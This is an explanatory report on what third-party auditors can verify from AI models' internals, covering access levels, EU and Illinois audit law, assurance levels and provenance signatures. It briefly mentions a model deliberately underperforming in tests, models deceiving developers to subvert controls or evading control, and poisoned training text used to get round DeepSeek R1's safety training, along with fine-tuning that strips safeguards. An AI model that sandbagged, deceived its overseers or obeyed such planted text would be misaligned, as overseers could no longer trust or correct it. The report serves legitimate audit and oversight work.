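# What third-party auditors can verify from the internals of AI models

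## What an audit of a model's internals is

In an audit of a model's internals, a body independent of the developer and its customers checks stated claims about an AI model by examining the numbers inside it as well as its answers. The practice is new. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, reported that the voluntary outside audits of leading models then publicly known had consisted mostly of sending the model inputs and analysing its outputs. That approach can miss problems that the test questions don't reveal. Examining the internals as well requires the auditor to interpret a very large collection of numbers and the developer to trust an outsider with its most valuable file.

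### A network small enough to work by hand

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs by long chains of multiplication and addition. Here is a toy one that scores loan applications from two inputs, income and debts, both in tens of thousands of dollars:

- A = max(0, 2 × income − 1 × debts)
- B = max(0, 2 × debts − 1 × income)
- score = 1 × A − 2 × B

The six multipliers are the weights. Training set them, and they stay the same for every applicant. A and B are intermediate units, and their values, which vary with the applicant, are the activations. An applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 2 gets A = 4 and B = 1, and so a score of 2. If her debts were 1, she would get A = 5, B = 0 and a score of 5.

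A gradient measures how fast one number in the network changes when another changes slightly. Raising the applicant's debts from 2 to 2.1 lowers her score from 2 to 1.5, so the gradient of the score with respect to debts is −5 at that point. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Auditors can also use gradients with respect to the inputs to find which small change would move the model most towards a failure.

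The weights file for this network contains six numbers and, usually, a label for the layer each belongs to. With the file and the formulas above, anyone could run the network exactly or compare it digit by digit with another copy. But the file need not contain the word "income", the past loans used to train the network, anyone's reasons for choosing those loans, or the score below which the bank turns people down. Large language models pose the same difficulty with billions of weights, and nobody can work out how they will behave just by looking at the weights.

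A model's weights also do not correspond one-to-one with its behaviour or its training data. Swapping A and B, along with their weights, changes the file but leaves every applicant's score the same. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same training data can yield many different models, depending on the design of the network and the settings of the training run. The weights are also only part of the product a customer uses. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list system prompts (standing instructions that a company places before each conversation), filters and software tools among the things that can change a product's risks without changing the weights.

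Researchers often study a model's internals with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as lying, from the model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. An intervention is a change researchers make to the internals to see how the output changes. For example, setting B to zero for the applicant with debts of 2 raises her score from 2 to 4, so B was lowering her score by two points.

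### Claim, criterion, evidence, conclusion

An audit starts from a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that is supposed to keep a certain accuracy when the test images contain random noise of a stated strength. The claim identifies the object (this classifier), the condition (that noise) and the criterion (the minimum accuracy). Evidence can include test results, logs, monitoring data and development records. The auditor then judges whether the evidence is good enough to support the claim, and states the scope of that conclusion. This judgement separates an audit from a test. A test with noisy images measures the classifier's accuracy on those images, but an auditor still has to decide how well the result supports the claim and which conditions it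 doesn't cover, such as fog or blur.

Cen and Alur express the step from evidence to conclusion mathematically by writing the requirement as a function g of the model f. The model is compliant if and only if g(f) ≤ 0. For example, if a hiring tool must select people from two groups at nearly the same rate, g is the gap between the two selection rates minus the permitted gap. If the true rates are 30% and 22% and the permitted gap is 5 percentage points, g is 3 points and the tool is not compliant.

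In practice the auditor sees only a sample, so she starts with a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong. If she presumes compliance, she bears the burden of proof and the company gains by handing over as little as possible, whereas presuming non-compliance gives the company a reason to disclose more. Under a presumption of compliance, finding no violation does not confirm that none exists. How much a clean result should reassure her depends on the audit's true positive rate, which is the chance that it would have caught a violation if there had been one.

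Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state openly how much confidence a conclusion deserves, and propose four assurance levels for doing so. At the lowest level, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. An example conclusion at that level is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the highest level, the conclusion is supposed to hold even if the company was actively trying to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. They estimated very loosely that an engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and several million dollars a year at the highest.

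Several related activities share methods with audits. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation running it. A developer can do one in-house and finish with a score. Certification is a body's decision to vouch that a product meets a standard, often for a limited time, and it may follow an audit. A regulator's inspection rests on legal power, whereas a voluntary audit depends on the company's consent. The closest example of inspection that Casper and colleagues give from another field is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reserves the word "auditability" for the design features and record-keeping that make an audit possible.

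The term "third-party auditor" has no settled definition. Cen and Alur include regulators and journalists but exclude anyone the audited company has hired. Brundage and colleagues accept auditors the company pays, as long as the fee does not depend on the result, though they want to move away from that arrangement.

### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added two of their own. In the table, fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples.

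| Access | What the auditor can reach | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of her choice and the resulting outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internals too, such as certain activations or the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| De facto white-box | All internals, through an interface that prevents copying of the weights | Gradient-based attacks, probes, interventions, fine-tuning |
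| White-box | All internals, without restriction | The same, plus copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, deployment details, results of internal tests | Checks on methods and data, better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access, such as information about how the company trained the model, is separate from access to the model itself. An auditor can have it without being able to run the model, or can have all the weights without knowing anything about the training. The two kinds of white-box access, having the weights and working through an interface, differ little. In principle, a good enough interface allows every analysis that an auditor could do with the weights themselves, so a developer who worries about the weights leaking can still let outsiders study the model.

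A later scheme adds information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels for outsiders who test whether a model could, say, help to build weapons:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information. It is less bare than it sounds: the evaluator also gets versions of the model without safety training, the model's written-out reasoning, and a switch to turn off the filters.
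- AL2 adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, and the probabilities behind each word, together with fuller information about the company's own tests.
- AL3 gives full access to activations and gradients, detailed breakdowns of the training data, and complete internal test reports.

Auditors get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3. In practice, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week or less.

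The two schemes differ on fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues group with white-box techniques and Charnock and colleagues group with grey-box ones. Charnock and colleagues also count some activations as grey-box access in their general taxonomy but leave them off the list for AL2. This matters more for an audit of internals, because an auditor then needs AL3 to run even a simple probe. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private.

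### The case for going deeper, and against

A language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, and without further assumptions no finite set of queries can guarantee how it will behave on the rest. Casper and colleagues list what access to internals adds to querying. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, which is far more efficient than guessing. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two closed models of 2023, on open models whose gradients they could see. Auditors can also fine-tune a model to bring out abilities that safety training has only hidden, since a small number of harmful examples can undo such training almost completely. Asking a model to explain itself is a poor substitute for examining its internals, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached the answer.

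Developers have serious reasons to limit auditors' access, and some of them concern trade secrets. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. Even modest access can leak information. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could use the probabilities a model assigns to each word to work out details of its size and design. An auditor who serves several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

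Theft of the weights would be worse, and would also harm the public, because a thief can run stolen weights without the developer's filters and monitoring. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, count states among the likely attackers. Opening training data to an auditor also raises privacy concerns. The data can contain personal information about people who have no part in the dispute, and data-protection law limits what a company may show.

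Casper and colleagues answer that other industries manage comparable risks. Auditors can work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, or develop their tests on a mock version of the model and submit them for the company to run on the real one. They add that a developer's own staff may be a bigger source of leaks, since AI companies regularly try to hire researchers from competitors. Their case is more persuasive on protecting secrets than on whether the tools for access are ready. They call designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure interface an open research problem. For example, an interface that returned the products of weights and activations might let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work but considered it unfeasible when they wrote.

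Cen and Alur conclude that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access, which lets the auditor query the trained model. Training data, a training procedure or an architecture without its weights can each lead to many different models, so none of them determines how the actual product behaves. Queries test that product directly. Cen and Alur also favor black-box access because it exposes few secrets, works before release, and allows the same test to be used on models of quite different design. They doubt that an auditor needs stronger access to check compliance with a rule about unequal hiring outcomes.

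This position is mostly compatible with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient*, by Casper and colleagues. Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is not always enough, and that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. The papers differ on the default level of access. Cen and Alur would start with queries and add access when the statistical test requires it, partly because a procedure built around one system's internals will not scale to many systems. Casper and colleagues would have access increase with the degree of scrutiny people want. Starting with queries seems sound for a claim about average outcomes over a known population, but less so when the worry is a rare failure on inputs nobody has thought of, or when the company knows the test. Cen and Alur say that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice, but a developer who has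 seen the questions can tune the answers, and Cen and Alur leave protection against manipulation to future work.

Even a deep audit covers only the models that the auditor inspects. Tlaie and Farrell hope that inspecting a model's internals will reveal its harmful abilities whatever product it ends up in, and for the inspected model it may. But Brundage and colleagues warn that companies keep many models and versions at once, so an auditor can be right about the flagship model and miss a riskier one that only employees use.

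### Four kinds of claim

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim they have to check. There are four kinds of claims about a model: identity, origin, property and cause.

Identity claims concern which model is in use. For example, a company might state that the model now answering its customers is the one that the auditor examined in March. Checking this requires at least black-box access to both models. The auditor sends each the same questions and compares the statistics of the answers, a method that Brundage and colleagues include in their second assurance level. A match is only probabilistic evidence that the models are the same. Showing that two model files are exactly identical requires comparing the files themselves or short fingerprints computed from them.

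An origin claim is a claim about how a developer made the model, such as that no patient records went into the training data. Checking this example requires outside-the-box access, because the weights contain no list of the training data. Auditors can sometimes test for a particular record by checking whether the model responds to it as it would to data it was trained on, and Tlaie and Farrell class such tests as grey-box. A positive result is evidence that the record was in the training data, but a negative result doesn't rule out that record or any other.

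Most of what people want to know about AI safety concerns a model's properties, meaning what it contains or tends to do. Casper and colleagues discuss an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Black-box access is enough to show that it does, because a few clear examples are sufficient, but showing that it does not is harder. With access to activations, the auditor can train a probe, a classifier that tries to predict from the model's internals whether a user has said she is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model has no information about the user's politics on which to base pandering, and that is stronger evidence than any number of even-handed answers. A single failed probe is weaker evidence, since a better one might have succeeded.

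Causal claims are the most demanding to check. One example is the claim that unit B, not unit A, is mainly responsible for the drop in the loan applicant's score when her debts rise from 1 to 2. Black-box access shows that the score falls from 5 to 2, but not how much each unit contributes. To find out, the auditor has to set B back to its earlier value, leave A alone and run the network again, which restores two of the three lost points. This requires at least grey-box access that lets the auditor change activations as well as read them. Tlaie and Farrell think access to single layers is enough for some experiments of this sort, while Casper and colleagues reserve the detailed study of a model's mechanisms for de facto white-box access and above.

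## What laws and audit standards allow and require

An auditor needs the developer's consent to look inside a model unless a law overrides it. The European Union's AI Act lets officials and the experts they appoint look without consent, and it requires sellers of some products to obtain a certificate from an outside body. In the United States, Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year. The rules differ in what the auditor may see, from unredacted documents to the model's weights, and in what she must conclude.

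### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act dates from 2024 and, with some exceptions, has applied since 2 August 2026. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and for AI systems with a particular use. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises "providers", the Act's term for the companies that put general-purpose models on the market.

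Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office examine a model on two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, which carries the text as of 27 July 2026. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Before requesting access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

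Article 92 is vague about how deep the access goes. It mentions source code and APIs, the interfaces through which software sends queries to a model, but not weights. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026. Article 2 of that regulation lists what a request may include:

- access through APIs
- internal access
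- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- access to inspect and modify the system state while someone is interacting with the model

This covers everything from black-box to white-box access. The last item seems broad enough to include intervention experiments, such as setting one unit of a network to zero partway through an answer. However, the regulation doesn't define "system state", so a provider could argue that it covers settings and stored memory but not activations.

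The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and for more. Providers must remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the connection, which matters because an evaluator who searches for failures automatically may need a very large number of queries. It can make the provider switch off any logging that would track what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to tune the model to the test.

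Access must suit the objectives of the particular evaluation, and the Commission specifies the means, components and time limit in a separate decision each time. A provider accused only of failing to produce a document could therefore reasonably object to handing over its weights. The regulation gives no right of access to private auditors hired by customers or insurers.

The European Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel. To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with this or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A past contract does not automatically rule an expert out. A stricter rule might have left few candidates, because people who know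 how to evaluate large models have often worked with the companies that make them. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

If an evaluation leads the Commission towards a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can see the unredacted file on terms the Commission sets, except for documents whose disclosure would do too much harm. An expert who based her case on a probe would therefore have to defend it against other specialists. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, on a *prima facie* finding of infringement (one that holds at first sight).

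Providers of general-purpose models can also use a code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments drawn up under the AI Act, to show that they meet their duties. According to the preamble of the Digital Omnibus, the regulation that amended the Act in 2026, such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the code has a good argument that it complies, but the Commission doesn't have to assume that it does.

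### Certifying high-risk systems

Among AI systems with a particular use, the Act's heaviest duties apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and others belong to products already covered by EU safety law, which Annex I lists. The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for Annex I products, to 2 August 2028. According to EUR-Lex, the reasons for the delay include the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules.

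Only some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that the authorities have designated to check products before sale. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve notified bodies. For products, the requirement depends on the safety law for that product, and the Omnibus clarifies that adding an AI safety component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside body.

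The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what a notified body may demand, and in what order. The body starts with the technical documentation. It then gets full access, including remote access, to the provider's training, validation and testing data sets, where relevant and as far as its task requires. It may ask the provider for further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can request the trained model and its parameters, including the weights, only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request.

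This order is closer to Cen and Alur's approach of starting with queries than to that of Casper and colleagues, but it differs from both by giving the notified body access to the training data well before the weights. It does so even though the data may contain personal information about thousands of people and the weights are usually harder to interpret. The reason is probably commercial, since Annex VII makes access to the model subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

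The order also makes some claims easier to check than others. A notified body can check claims about the origin of the training data early and directly. It can use tests to check many claims about a system's properties, such as its accuracy on faces of different ages. But it can check a claim about what causes an error inside the network only once it can show that other methods are not enough. If a face recognition system performs badly for one group, the body can refuse the certificate on the test results alone, so it may never have a reason to investigate the cause.

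Article 4a of the amended Act (EUR-Lex) sometimes allows a provider to process sensitive personal data, such as data about people's ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. No other party may access the data, and the provider must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. An auditor who arrives later may therefore find only the provider's records of why it needed the data. Article 4a does not settle whether a notified body counts as another party.

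At the end of the assessment, the notified body gives its conclusions and its reasoning. If the system meets the requirements, the provider gets a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. If it doesn't, the body must refuse and explain why in detail. If the training data fails the legal requirement, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body periodically audits the provider's quality management. It can also visit the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and can retest certified systems.

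The Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for pre-market assessments of certain high-risk systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission delegates the testing to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. The AI Office can also carry out inspections for the systems it supervises. According to EUR-Lex, its officials' powers include entering business premises in the Union, examining and copying data and other records, questioning staff and sealing rooms. A voluntary auditor has to negotiate for this sort of outside-the-box access.

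If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without certification until it significantly changes the design. Similarly, the provider of a certified system must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance. An auditor could compare two weights files to see whether they differ, but this wouldn't show whether the difference is legally significant. For example, retraining on a few new photographs could change every number in the file but hardly affect the results.

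### What the logs have to contain

Article 12 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs, starting on the same two dates, in December 2027 and August 2028. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow how the system performs after sale, and monitor its operation.

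Article 12 is more specific about one group of biometric systems, those that identify people remotely. At a minimum, their logs must contain:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database against which the system checked its input
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Suppose police use such a system at a railway station and it wrongly matches a traveller to a wanted man. An auditor could use the log to find the time, the watch list, the image of the traveller's face and the officer who confirmed the match. The log need not contain activations, and without them it would not show which features of the image raised the score. An auditor with the image and the exact version of the model could run it again and record the activations, but Article 12 does not require anyone to keep that version.

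The Act's minimum list, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes only inputs that led to a match, so a provider could comply without storing the faces that the system failed to recognise. An auditor could then study false alarms in detail but would have no records for reconstructing the misses. Recording what happens inside a running model takes additional tools, which the Act leaves to the provider's choice.

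### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois instead relies on a private auditor whom the developer hires and pays. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

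Accounts differ on how new Illinois's audit requirement is. Capitol News Illinois reported that New York's law required a single independent audit, when a developer became large enough for the law to apply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the Illinois requirement has no counterpart in California or New York. Under either account, Illinois is the first state to require an audit every year.

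The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with biological weapons and a model evading its developer's control.

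The first audits are due from the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in the safety of such models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

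The Act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for her task, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. It doesn't mention weights, activations or queries to the model. An auditor could argue that "all materials" includes the model when she can't otherwise check a claim, and a developer could reply that "materials" means documents. The developer may also impose security rules, such as requiring review on its own premises and limiting note-taking or copying. An auditor can still read a risk assessment under such rules, but they could prevent her from training a probe on millions of activations unless the developer lets her run her software and keep the results on its computers.

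The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that contains these duties. She must also explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and describe the audit's methods and the kind of information she reviewed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Readers outside the company will therefore depend on the auditor's judgement about the redacted material.

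Most of the duties under audit are procedural. The auditor can check whether the company published its framework, reviewed it within the year and followed its own steps before a release. But the same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could lead the auditor to examine the model. For example, a developer might state that its new model cannot help with biological weapons. An outside specialist might then fine-tune the model on a few examples and find that safety training had only hidden the ability.

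The declaration was false, but that alone does not establish a breach. The Illinois General Assembly exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The auditor would have to find out what the company knew, whether it had tried fine-tuning, and whether a careful developer would have. The experiment on the model would give her a reason to ask, and she would look for the answers in test reports, messages and interviews.

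Illinois may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative way to comply with the Act, but only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those the Act requires. A developer that chooses this alternative and then fails to meet the federal requirements violates the Illinois Act.

### How sure the auditor has to be

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but doesn't name a standard or a level of confidence. Brundage and colleagues explain that reviewers and auditors in other industries give either limited or reasonable assurance, and that reasonable assurance implies more confidence. A favourable report with limited assurance may mean little more than that the auditor noticed no glaring problem in what she examined.

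Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to AI companies with four proposed AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. These measure confidence in a conclusion, while Charnock and colleagues' levels, AL1 to AL3, measure access. Each AAL builds on the evidence from the level below. In the table, a safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe.

| Level and duration | Evidence the auditor needs | What she does with it | What can still escape her |
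|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on and off; the model's written-out reasoning; written confirmations about training | Runs private tests for dangerous abilities; reads documents; interviews key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; parts of the training data; the full safety case | Repeats some of the company's tests; looks for deliberate underperformance; checks that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas she did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
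| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs and computing records; internal safety messages | Studies the models' internals in depth; monitors changes continuously; reviews major decisions as they happen | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections | Uses hardware attestation; destroys sample hardware to look for tampering; has several independent teams check the same claims | Entirely new ways of evading the checks; unknown flaws in cryptography |

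The most important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1 the auditor relies on the company's word, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some fields would not call this an audit at all. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. In their example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditors reproduced the company's tests of its model's abilities and confirmed that the company followed its own procedure for approving a release. That is close to what Illinois wants to know. An Illinois auditor who only read documents and interviewed managers could word the conclusion the same way with much weaker evidence.

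Other parts of the laws correspond less closely to the levels. Under its 2026 regulation, the Commission can demand access similar in depth to AAL-3, but an evaluation has a limited purpose and a deadline, whereas AAL-3 involves years of monitoring across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor at AAL-3. An Illinois audit paid for by the developer, which the law permits, would not meet that condition, however much the auditor could see.

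Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of that year. They gave early 2027 and late 2027 as possible dates for the top two levels if significant investment began soon. These dates are guesses by people who want that investment, and they called both later dates uncertain.

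They also propose that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as standards for financial audits already provide. The company could dispute this through a fair process. A developer that withheld its model's activations could not then benefit from the auditor finding nothing in them. The Illinois Act has no equivalent rule, though an auditor could report the refusal when describing the information she reviewed. In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't grant access.

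### What would count as proof of compliance

None of these laws specifies a finding from a model's weights or activations that would prove compliance. They regulate who may inspect a model, what they may inspect and by which procedure, but leave the auditor to connect the findings with the legal requirements. The Commission's 2026 regulation mentions weights only as something the Commission may request access to. Annex VII sets out when a notified body may see a high-risk system's parameters to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It doesn't describe what in those parameters would show that the system was robust or accurate enough.

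The assurance levels have the same gap. Brundage and colleagues list comprehensive research on models' internals among the methods of AAL-3, but don't specify what result a model must achieve. None of their four example conclusions depends on reading what a model computes. From the lowest level to the highest, the conclusions concern the system's behaviour in tests, the company's tests and release procedure, its record of training runs, and its compliance with restrictions on fine-tuning, which is shown by hardware attestation and cryptographic logs.

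A new EU ban comes closer to a criterion for internals. The Omnibus prohibits the sale of AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. According to the text on EUR-Lex, it also covers other systems that lack adequate safeguards if their design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".

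Evidence about how a model was built is therefore relevant to the legal test, though it is a test for a violation. An auditor can still show most easily that an outcome is reproducible by reproducing it, which takes only queries. White-box access would help assess modification, since an auditor could measure how little fine-tuning it takes to make an image model produce the forbidden material. Someone would then have to decide whether, say, an hour of fine-tuning on 50 pictures is "significant", because the ban sets no figure.

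Training data is the only area where Annex VII attaches a definite consequence to a finding: a system that fails the data requirement must be retrained. The evidence for that finding comes from the data sets, which are outside the model. A notified body might examine the data more closely after finding a suspicious pattern in the weights, but the Annex attaches no consequence to the pattern itself.

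The Illinois Act requires each large developer to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a published framework and to comply with that framework. A developer could use the framework to create its own audit criterion. If it promised not to release any model in which a specified probe detected deception above a stated rate, the auditor would have to check the probe's results, which come from the model's activations, when judging whether the developer had substantially complied. But the Act doesn't require such a promise, and the developer would choose the probe and the rate.

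The same Act counts some deception by a model as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. Deception counts only if the model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An investigator trying to tell deception from an ordinary error might well want to know what information the model had when it gave a false answer, but the Act doesn't require this inquiry or set a standard for it.

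There are good reasons to leave the criteria open. Methods for reading a model's internals are new, and a legal pass mark based on one of them could soon be out of date. Developers could also train models towards a known pass mark. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and the criteria to be protected against gaming. But with open criteria, two competent auditors could examine the same weights and disagree about compliance, with no agreed standard for deciding between them.

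In the EU, more precise criteria would most naturally go in harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following one gives a provider a presumption of conformity, which following a code of practice does not. Delays in producing these standards were one reason the EU postponed the law for high-risk systems, so a notified body preparing for December 2027 may still have to decide what evidence it would need from a model's parameters.

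## Provenance records and tests of a model's origin

A developer might say that it trained a model from scratch instead of building on a competitor's, or that it left patient records out of the training data. An auditor can check such claims against the records the developer kept during training and look for traces of the model's history in the finished weights. The developer's records can describe every step of training, but because the developer writes them, they are easier to falsify than the weights. The weights reveal more about which model the developer started from than about the data it used.

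### What a signature proves

Most provenance records depend on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight in the file gives a different string. Anyone who has the published hash can check whether their copy of the file is the original. To show who published the file, the developer signs the hash with a secret key, and others check the signature with the matching public key. *Sentry* (2025) describes this procedure in Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software.

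A model usually consists of many files, so OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, has a standard for signing them together. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue this way and explains that the signed bundle lists every file with its hash. The check therefore fails if someone replaces the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, even if the weights are unchanged.

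IBM signs its Granite models. To check a signature, a user downloads the files and runs a command that includes the identity she expects, in this case an IBM email address. If the check succeeds, she knows that the holder of that identity signed exactly these files, but not how IBM made them. A developer could train a model on stolen data and still sign it with a valid signature.

OpenSSF is working on adding information about training to model signatures, such as the data sources and the hardware used. A signature would then show that the developer made these statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they were true. It would still help an auditor who later found contrary evidence, because the company could not quietly revise its account.

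*OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post by the developer ralphbean, distinguishes model signatures from provenance attestations and bills of materials. A provenance attestation describes how someone built the model, and a bill of materials lists the model's components, including training datasets and any earlier model it builds on. CycloneDX, a format for bills of materials that covers AI models, is an international standard, ECMA-424.

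An accurate bill of materials can still fail to reveal malicious text in a model's training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put such text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get around the model's safety training. A list naming those repositories would not have revealed it. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep tamper-proof logs and auditable records of what data they used and where it came from, but consider such defences significantly underdeveloped.

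Signatures are also useful only if someone checks them. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies such as NVIDIA sign their models, but operators have to check the signatures by hand when they load a model onto a server. Operators also often quantize a model to save memory, storing each weight with fewer digits. This changes the file, so the developer's signature no longer matches it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this problem a "verifiability gap".

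Anyone who quantizes or fine-tunes the model can sign the new version. But *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that signing rapidly becomes more complex as more parties sign. It also finds no efficient way to bind a signed record of the training data to the models derived from that data.

Many models have no record of their origin. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million of them in July 2026. Developers can state which model theirs is based on, but the site doesn't require or verify this. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent. To trace the origin of these models, an auditor has to work from the weights.

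### A test based on reordering

Before training a model from scratch, a developer sets its weights to random numbers. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call two models independent if they started from separately drawn random weights, even if the developers then trained both on the same data. A fine-tuned model is not independent of its parent, because it started from the parent's weights.

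The test uses the fact that swapping a network's hidden units (the intermediate units inside a layer), along with their weights, doesn't change its answers. This is true of A and B in the loan-scoring network and of the thousands of hidden units in each layer of a language model.

The order of the units in a layer is also random. Their starting weights all come from the same random process, and the usual training methods adjust each unit by the same rule regardless of its position. If the same units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. Every ordering of the finished model was therefore equally likely.

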